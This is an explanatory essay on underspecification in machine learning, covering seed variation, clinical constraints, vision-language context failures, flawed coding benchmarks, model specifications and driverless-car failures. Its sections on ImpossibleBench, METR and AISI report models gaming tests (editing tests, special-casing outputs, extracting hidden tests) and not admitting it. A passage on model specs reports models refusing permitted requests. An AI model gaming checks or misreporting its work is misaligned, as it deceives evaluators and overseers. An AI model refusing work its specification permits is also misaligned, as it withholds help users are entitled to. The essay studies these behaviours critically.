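A developer who finds the rule layer too brittle can delete it, train one network on labelled examples, and accept the network once it scores well on images held back from training. The labels and the score are then the whole specification, and its gaps are harder to find than those in a written rule. One way to find them is to build several models with the same score and look for inputs on which they disagree.

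### One score, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define underspecification through the set of near-equal models that a training procedure could return. If *R*(*f*) is the expected error of model *f* on held-out data from the training distribution, and *ε* is a difference too small to matter, the procedure is underspecified when many models belong to the set

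$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Having many models that pass the same held-out test is harmless if they all behave alike everywhere. If they behave differently on the images a system meets in use, the behaviour the developer gets depends on chance details of training, such as the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

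D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. In a standard model, *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* is the average number of days for which that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate

$$r = \beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

Early case counts therefore determine *r* but not *β* or *D*. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 0.7 and *D* = 2. The two curves match at first, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5% at the peak of the second. More accurate early counts would not distinguish the two epidemics, so epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

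A different fault arises when the training data contain a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so a model that didn't use them would have scored worse. Every retrained model should therefore learn to rely on them, whereas the cues should vary from one seed to the next if the data don't determine which ones a model uses.

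### Retraining with a new seed

To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger network pretrained on a far bigger image collection, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times. After confirming that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they stress-tested the models on ImageNet-C, which corrupts ImageNet pictures with effects such as pixelation or simulated snow, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

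The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their strongest level.

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
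| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about ten points apart on pixelated images. The same 50 networks would span about half a point on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A developer who kept the network with the best ImageNet score would learn almost nothing about how it handles pixelated images, because none of the correlations between the two scores was distinguishable from zero. The correlation with ObjectNet scores was somewhat stronger, at 0.47 (rank correlation) for BiT.

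The seed still explains only a small part of the failure. ResNet-50 lost 56 points on average when the images were pixelated, and choosing the best of the 50 runs would have recovered at most a few of them. The runs also share errors on ObjectNet. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures, so they agreed on 49.1%. Since each was right on only 25.9%, they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Something common to all the runs, in the data or the design of the network, produced those errors.

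D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise on two medical systems intended for real use. The first detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions that differed only in how the last stage of training began had similar accuracy on the four camera types in the training data. Their accuracy varied more on a new camera type, by a larger margin than the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) would explain (*p* = 0.007). Two of the ten gave probabilities that were almost equally reliable on the original four camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

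The evidence from the second system, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy varied more between versions for some skin types than it did overall. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.03). With four independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

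Seed effects have persisted since 2020. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six runs of the same training procedure for a speech model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from one collection and by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another. The run that scored best on the first collection scored worst on the second.

Seed effects also complicate claims that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the statistical test for medical-imaging comparisons, which raises the amount of evidence needed to show that one method is better. The same caution applies to gains of about one point, such as those from the ROAD-R penalty, unless the experimenters averaged over several runs.

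### Forcing models apart

Changing the seed is a weak way to search for alternatives, because training tends to lead to similar solutions from most starting points. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models at once and penalised any two that relied on the same evidence. The penalty uses each model's *input gradient*, a list of how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For models *f*₁ and *f*₂ it is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients:

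$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{(\nabla f_1 \cdot \nabla f_2)^2}{\|\nabla f_1\|^2\,\|\nabla f_2\|^2}$$

Suppose every training picture of a bird contains greenery and no picture of a car does. Let *x*₁ measure bird-like shape and *x*₂ greenery, so that both equal 1 for birds and 0 for cars. One model outputs *x*₁ and another outputs *x*₂, and both are right on every training picture. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is 0, whereas it would be 1 for two copies of either model. The two models disagree on a picture of a bird on a city street, where *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.

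With real images, the penalty alone produced useless variety, because models could satisfy it by each depending on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty to discourage sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. They used unlabelled images, including some like the test images, to estimate which changes do occur.

The first experiment with the method used collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% when that tile determined the label in the test, and about 50%, no better than guessing, when one of the others did. With both penalties, eight models and some further refinement, the best model for each tile averaged 85.4% across the four tests.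 Training directly on the test conditions gave 85.5%.

The second test used microscope images of tissue, which a model must classify as tumour or normal. The training and test images came from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept an existing network fixed and retrained only its last layer. With ordinary training, accuracy at the test hospitals was 68.4% and varied little between random seeds, so the task would have seemed well specified in a seed test. When they trained twelve last layers to differ from one another, some scored well above that figure and others well below it, and the best model after refinement reached 82.5%. The fixed network was therefore already extracting useful evidence that ordinary training had left unused.

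Getting those best scores requires knowing which model to pick. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not identify it, and the model that did best at one set of new hospitals was usually not the best at another. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, in-domain accuracy is not enough to select the model that works elsewhere. When two models give identical answers on every held-out image, any score calculated from those answers is also identical, so it can't show which model to choose.

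A shortcut that fails on one held-out image in 1,000 lowers a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, about as much as changing the random seed moved the ImageNet scores in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. A model that doesn't use the shortcut could therefore easily score lower than one that does.

Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide to which kind of network to use, though it is poor for choosing among models with nearly equal scores. BiT, for example, beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also on every stress test in the table.

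A small labeled sample from the place where the model will be used can solve the selection problem. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the images from the test hospitals (fewer than 1,000 images), accuracy on that sample correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the rest. A hospital can collect such a sample before it starts using a system. A driverless car maker can do the same for a new city, but not for rare events that nobody has recorded there yet.

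### Doctors' expectations as constraints

People can also supply the missing information directly. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) does this with the records of 85,432 prostate-cancer patients, using 23 facts about each to predict survival ten years after treatment. Because the data are tables instead of images, it is easy to see what a model has learned about each fact.

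An ordinary ensemble of decision trees sometimes predicted better survival when the cancer's stage or a blood marker was worse and everything else was unchanged. These reversals also occurred in ranges with many patients. Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians and, after further discussion with one of their clinical collaborators, identified nine variables, including age and tumour stage, that should only lower predicted survival as they increase. They then trained a second model that had to follow this rule for all nine.

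Both models scored 0.77 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. The constraints improved the score only with the smallest training sets, of 100 or 200 patients. With more data the scores matched, but the two models' predictions for individual patients had not fully converged even with 8,000 patients. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge lowered performance.

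The equal scores mean that doctors can have a model that behaves sensibly with no measured loss in performance, but this test provides no evidence that the constrained model's predictions are more accurate. If a common belief among clinicians were wrong but the error barely affected the score, the procedure would build the error into the model.

Vallon and colleagues also showed six clinicians pairs of explanations, one from each model, for 216 patients. The more the explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to prefer the constrained model (*p* = 0.031). However, the models had learned from only 400 patients, and only one clinician judged each case. Clinicians had also chosen the constraints, which makes the preference partly circular. Still, the result shows that experts can sometimes recognise behaviour that a score misses, if they see it in a form they can read.

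A constraint such as "survival falls with stage" specifies whether the output rises or falls as an input increases, unlike the "not both" rules in ROAD-R. Clinicians could state nine such constraints because the inputs were already named quantities. A similar constraint is hard to write for the pixels that make up a pedestrian.

### Objects in the wrong place

Image researchers were looking for shortcuts by changing the context of objects well before D'Amour and colleagues varied the seed. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph, such as an elephant, and pasted it at different positions in another, such as a picture of a living room. They then ran detectors on each version. The detectors sometimes missed the elephant or changed its label as it moved. They also relabeled other objects, including some that the elephant did not touch.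 A rule that tests for a chair could therefore return a different result because of an elephant on the other side of the room.

The same year, Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested models on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The models recognised animals well at the cameras that had supplied the training pictures but much less well at new ones, although the species were the same. Systems that only classified the picture lost more accuracy than those that also located the animal. A held-out set drawn from the original cameras would not have revealed the problem, because each camera's background would appear in both the training and test pictures.

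ObjectNet followed in 2019 and varied backgrounds, viewpoints and the orientation of objects. Unlike pasted pictures, its images are real photographs, so editing artefacts such as cut edges and mismatched lighting can't explain why ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.9% on ImageNet to 25.9% on ObjectNet. Unfamiliar viewpoints contributed to the drop as well as unfamiliar rooms. The two figures also cover different categories, because ObjectNet shares only 113 with ImageNet.

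### Vision-language models and unlikely scenes

The networks in those experiments learned from far fewer pictures than today's vision-language models. To see whether the newer models still depend on context, Li, Ling and colleagues (*ORIC*, 2025) asked them whether a named object was present in a photograph. In a pilot with 50 questions, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 100 on expected objects. When the researchers used the same photographs but asked about objects that were present but out of place, or absent but plausible, such as a sheep in a field that held only a cow, the score fell to about 61. Guessing would give about 50. With 50 hand-picked questions, the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way.

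The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and the failure there is milder. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6. GPT-5 missed 29% of the out-of-place objects and wrongly reported 11% of the absent ones as present. Some of the misses are due to size, because the method for choosing out-of-place objects favours small ones. But even for large objects, GPT-5 found only 84%, compared with 94% on an older benchmark with ordinary questions. The test may also be harder for GPT-5 than for other models, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose the out-of-place objects. They gave it a list of the other things in the scene and kept the objects it expected to be absent.

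Li and colleagues tested two ordinary detectors that accept any object name as a query, and neither solved the problem. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro found 92% of the out-of-place objects, well above GPT-5, but also reported 45% of the absent ones as present. OWLv2 reported fewer absent objects but found only 63% of the out-of-place ones. Both had overall scores of about 72.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) tested how an object's surroundings affect a model's ability to name it. They used image-editing software to replace an object in a photograph, such as a laptop on an office desk, with others that suited the scene well, moderately or badly. Several open vision-language models then had to name the object in a marked region. Accuracy was about 80% for both the original object and a newly generated object of the same type, so the editing itself did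 little harm. It fell to about 50% for different objects that suited the scene well and to about 40% for those that suited it moderately or badly.

Most of the loss therefore came from changing the object, perhaps because the replacements were harder to name, and only about ten points came from the poor fit. Obscuring parts of the picture with noise gives better evidence about context. When Merlo and colleagues hid the surroundings, the models got better at naming objects that didn't belong there. When they partly hid the object instead, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50% for the original objects and for new ones of the same type, and almost to zero for all the other replacements. The models were evidently using the desk around a hidden laptop to identify it. This usually helps, but it gives the wrong answer when the partly hidden object is unusual.

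Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated stranger pictures, including burning ice and a cat taller than the buildings around it. The best model they tested, GPT-4.1, scored 60%, against 86% on ordinary generated pictures. People scored 96% on the strange ones. These percentages exaggerate the number of mistakes, because each picture comes with six questions and counts only if a model gets all six right. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a single question would be

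$$0.60^{1/6} \approx 0.92 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.86^{1/6} \approx 0.975$$

Its error rate per question would then be about 8% on the strange pictures, roughly three times the 2.5% on the ordinary ones. One of the six questions was also too easy on the ordinary set, because the models could answer it from common sense alone. When Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary pictures with random noise, the models still answered that question correctly more than 95% of the time on average.

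GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 62%, on objects in unlikely places and lowest, at 45%, on objects whose state or use contradicted their function. Road users do odd things as well as appear in odd places. A mattress in the road is out of place, while a traffic light on the back of a lorry is in a normal place but has the wrong function.

### How far scale and broader data help

There is good reason to expect larger models with more varied training data to make fewer of these mistakes, because a bigger collection includes more birds on city streets, and each one is evidence against the greenery shortcut. The usual view is that such models will stop making the mistakes altogether. Teney and colleagues doubt that scale is enough by itself, since the missing information must come from somewhere. The two views are compatible if the question is whether the extra pictures contain the relevant exceptions.

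The comparison between ResNet-50 and BiT supports both. BiT doubled accuracy on ObjectNet, from 26% to 52%, and raised accuracy under motion blur fivefold. It made 43% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 35% fewer on ObjectNet, so the improvement was slightly smaller in unfamiliar settings. Two BiT runs disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures, half the rate for ResNet-50. But each run was wrong on about 48% of the pictures, so the two must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23%. BiT's results under altered contrast also varied more between seeds than those of the smaller ResNet-50. These models date from 2020, and their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

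*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) is a more recent benchmark of pictures edited so that the correct answer contradicts a model's priors. The table gives percentage accuracy on these pictures. The numbers in the Qwen names are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Existence | Counting | Fashion | Industry | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.9 | 14.8 | 32.5 | 51.7 | 27.2 |
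| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.4 | 13.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 19.5 | 42.6 | 67.3 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 31.5 |

Increasing model size from 8 to 32 billion parameters more than doubled accuracy at judging whether an object was present, but made no useful difference to counting. GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93% on the original pictures to 15% on the edited ones, and in nearly all its counting errors it gave the expected answer. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar collapse when pictures show the wrong number of legs or wheels, while people remain close to perfect. When the models in that study answered incorrectly, they gave less attention to the parts that needed counting. On industrial pictures, however, GPT-5 did better on the edited versions than on the originals, where its accuracy was 73%.

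Targeted training data produced a smaller gain of a different kind. Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 questions about objects that were either out of place or plausible but absent, and rewarded correct answers. Its overall score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. About four-fifths of the improvement came from rejecting absent objects, where accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. The share of out-of-place objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. For a car, finding out-of-place objects matters more, because an object that the model misses can't trigger any later check.

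None of these tests focused on driving, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 have both since been replaced by newer models, which may well have closed some of the gaps. The unevenness is harder to dismiss, because moving up one model size greatly improved performance on one task but not on a related task. A developer therefore can't assume that a fix for missing objects will also work for miscounted ones.

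The seed test is also harder to run on large models. All 30 BiT runs began from the same pretrained network, so they shared any accidents of pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues could examine pretraining only with BERT, a language model of 340 million parameters, which they pretrained five times and then adapted 20 times each. On a test of sentence similarity, the 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They differed greatly in how far their answers followed gender stereotypes about jobs, and part of that difference came from the pretraining run. Few developers could afford five pretraining runs of a current vision-language model, and a customer who licenses one receives the result of a single run.

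## Tests of written specifications for large models

A developer can state a requirement as tests that the output must pass or as text that the model reads, instead of relying on labels. Construction researchers, for example, have given vision-language models a one-line safety rule to apply. Most of the evidence on how well such specifications work comes from programming and chat rather than vision tasks. In those fields, anyone can read the specification and compare it with what a capable model did, which is much harder with thousands of labelled pictures.

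### What an objective leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, who can't turn every goal into workable terms. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises an objective that leaves out some of what people value.

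Their model describes the world as a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but the attributes all draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The objective includes only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

The proof rests on a single trade. Suppose the system has settled on a final state *s*\* in which an omitted attribute *k* is still above its minimum. The system could lower *k* by a small amount *ε*, which frees resources, and use them to raise a mentioned attribute *j* by some amount *δ*:

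$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j$$

Here *e* marks which attribute changes. The new state is possible and scores higher on the objective, so *s*\* wasn't the final state. Therefore, if the process settles, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. This can happen without any hostility to the omitted attributes, because the system has a use for the resources they take up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, then raises the two mentioned attributes equally and lowers the other two equally:

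| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. After the second row, each gain in the objective reduces true value, and the last step adds 0.14 to the objective while reducing true value by 1.86. The loss stops there because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would free up nothing. A stronger theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall a long way.

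The theorem assumes that everything competes for the same resources. A team with a fixed labelling budget and a score that covers only hats and vests has a reason not to label gloves. But training on more pictures taken at dusk could improve the detection of all three, including the gloves that the score omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a designer can avoid the loss by revising the objective so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. In the table, that means stopping or changing the objective at the second row. The guarantee holds only if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions. Holding the omitted attributes constant would work too, but the designer would have to know what they are.

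### Tests that reject correct programs

A programmer's test suite is about as explicit as a specification can be. It runs a program *f* on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones:

$$\text{pass}(f) \iff f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The suite accepts any program that gives the right results on those *n* inputs, whatever it does on other inputs. It also rejects a good program if some *yᵢ* depends on a choice that the written task left open.

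SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for some time a standard measure of how well models write code. For each problem, the model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, many of which the project's developers wrote to check their own repair. The fix passes if it satisfies those tests and breaks nothing that worked before.

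OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a specific implementation detail. For example, one problem is to make a drawing tool show Python type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. One of these problems describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests cover three faults that the original programmers had repaired together. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

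OpenAI says in its summary that all 82 problems have tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed account it attributes the faults to the tests, the problem description or both. In either case, a model can solve the problem as written and still fail the tests.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. This selection favours problems whose tests reject good answers, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems were faulty, the overall share of faulty problems would be 16.4%. The selection also misses tests that are weak enough to accept wrong answers, because o3 would have passed them every time.

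OpenAI develops models that the benchmark scores, so it had some interest in blaming the tests, but anyone can check the examples. Experts had already screened the problems for these same faults. In 2024, three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and the benchmark consists of the 500 that passed.

A high score had also stopped being good evidence of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

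OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The two reviews differed most over tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks, while the agents' review reported it for only 4.1%.

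The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorized solutions or lucky guesses could explain others.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The model could not see the tests in either benchmark. A model that can see them may try to pass the tests instead of doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by altering the tests so they contradicted the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had violated the specification.

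On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Models sometimes edited the tests. They also wrote programs that changed their output based on how many times the test had called them, or objects that compared as equal to anything.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on simpler, single-file problems. Under the loosest wording, which also asked the model to pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory tasks. That request was impossible to follow, but the rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed it. Telling the model to stop and explain any faulty test cut the rate to 1%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%, while letting the model hand the problem to a person lowered it to 9%. That option reduced cheating much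 less in Claude Opus 4.1. An instruction about faulty tests can therefore prevent much of the cheating, but someone must first realise that the tests might be faulty.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found the same behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

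The horizon then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded. The estimated horizon could therefore be below, above or equal to 20 hours.

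Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could have. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different skill. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

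METR counts a strategy as cheating if it exploits a bug or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Somebody has to decide what was expected, so the definition of cheating has open texture too. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

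### Setting written principles against each other

AI companies also write long texts, called *model specifications*, that describe how their models should behave in general. A specification might tell a model to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information. During training, the model's answers are judged against the specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where specifications give conflicting or insufficient guidance.

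The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, so doing the task as asked conflicts with good business judgement. The researchers also generated versions in which the user leans towards one of the values, bringing the total to over 410,000 scenarios.

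Twelve models from four companies answered. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then a model placed each answer on the scale. The disagreement score for scenario *x* is the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for high disagreement at a standard deviation of 1.5, which is what results if six models score 1 and six score 4 on one value. More than 70,000 scenarios reached this threshold.

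Disagreement among all twelve models is weak evidence about any one specification, because the companies train their models on different specifications. The better test used five OpenAI models that share OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models read the specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied, with "ambiguous" counting as a failure.

| Scenarios (1,000 sampled from each group) | All five models comply | All five fail |
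|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers to the same request, at least one answer should satisfy a consistent specification. If none does, the specification may rule out every possible answer. Zhang and colleagues describe such a conflict in requests for information that could be used for either research or harm, where helping breaks a safety principle and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

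Other scenarios exposed gaps in the specification rather than contradictions. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defence, and the judges passed every answer. Only some models suggested other ways to stay safe, and the specification gives no basis for preferring their answers.

The judges themselves disagreed about what the text means. One user asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet held that leaving out established theories broke the requirement to be factual. Over 5,000 answers, two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. Since they flagged about 40% of answers, they would have agreed on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% by chance. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

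$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate, and it weakens their other results. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote of the judges, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. A figure that depends so much on the judging rule can't be a precise count of faults in the specification. Some failures may also come from the models rather than the specification, and the scenarios are deliberately awkward, so the rates don't describe everyday requests. The method is more convincing for finding passages that need rewriting than for counting them.

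Comparing models can miss problems on which the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Comparing retrained image classifiers likewise doesn't reveal the errors they share.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two methods that the legal system uses to deal with unclear rules. They gave models instructions modelled on the principles that judges use to read statutes, and they repeatedly rewrote the rules to make them less ambiguous. Both methods made interpretations more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate, and He and colleagues claim only initial promise.

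### Whether common sense fills the gaps

One reply is that a capable model doesn't need a complete specification. People follow incomplete instructions all the time, and a model that has learned how people talk and work should be able to infer what the instructions leave out.

The best direct test is by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements, and checked how often the models met the others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did better than the smaller Llama 3.3.

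The share fell to 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. For instance, a travel adviser should warn about visas only when the trip crosses a border. Conditional requirements resemble the exceptions that programmers struggle to list in a rule layer, so common sense helped least in the cases that written rules also tend to handle worst.

A model's inferences about unstated requirements can also change without notice. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to a newer version of a model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. This is another case of underspecification, since two versions that both follow the written prompt can differ on everything it leaves out. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem,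 because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones very likely infer more and handle long prompts better.

Greater ability doesn't help a model when the missing information can't be inferred. OpenAI's auditors separated ambiguities that a programmer could settle by reading nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably guess, such as the name `get_annotation`. A vision-language model on a building site may well work out that a helmet on a shelf protects nobody, but it has to be told whether that site requires helmets in the car park.

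A model can also know what people want and not do it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code even though METR had tested the instructions for clarity. When asked, the models showed that they knew users didn't want this. ImpossibleBench offers similar evidence, since GPT-5 stopped at faulty tests when told to and so could almost certainly recognise them. In these cases the models had the common sense, but their training had not made them act on it reliably.

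More recent evidence is mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than reading a safety rule sensibly, but it is similar to writing a good specification, and this evidence suggests that people can't yet leave specification writing to the models.

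As a compromise, Yang and colleagues suggest testing which requirements a model already meets and stating only the others. This raised accuracy by 4.8% on average, and one version of the method also cut prompt length by 43%. Someone still has to list the requirements and build a check for each one, and the tests need repeating whenever the model changes.

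## Crash investigations and recalls of driverless cars

Crash and recall records contain examples of at least four ways a driverless car can fail. The table illustrates each with the rule "stop for a school bus with flashing red lights".

| Type of failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | The software has no instruction for school buses, so the car overtakes one like any parked bus | Write the rule |
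| Rules in conflict | A fire engine comes up behind, and the car moves past the bus to clear the way | Decide which rule takes priority |
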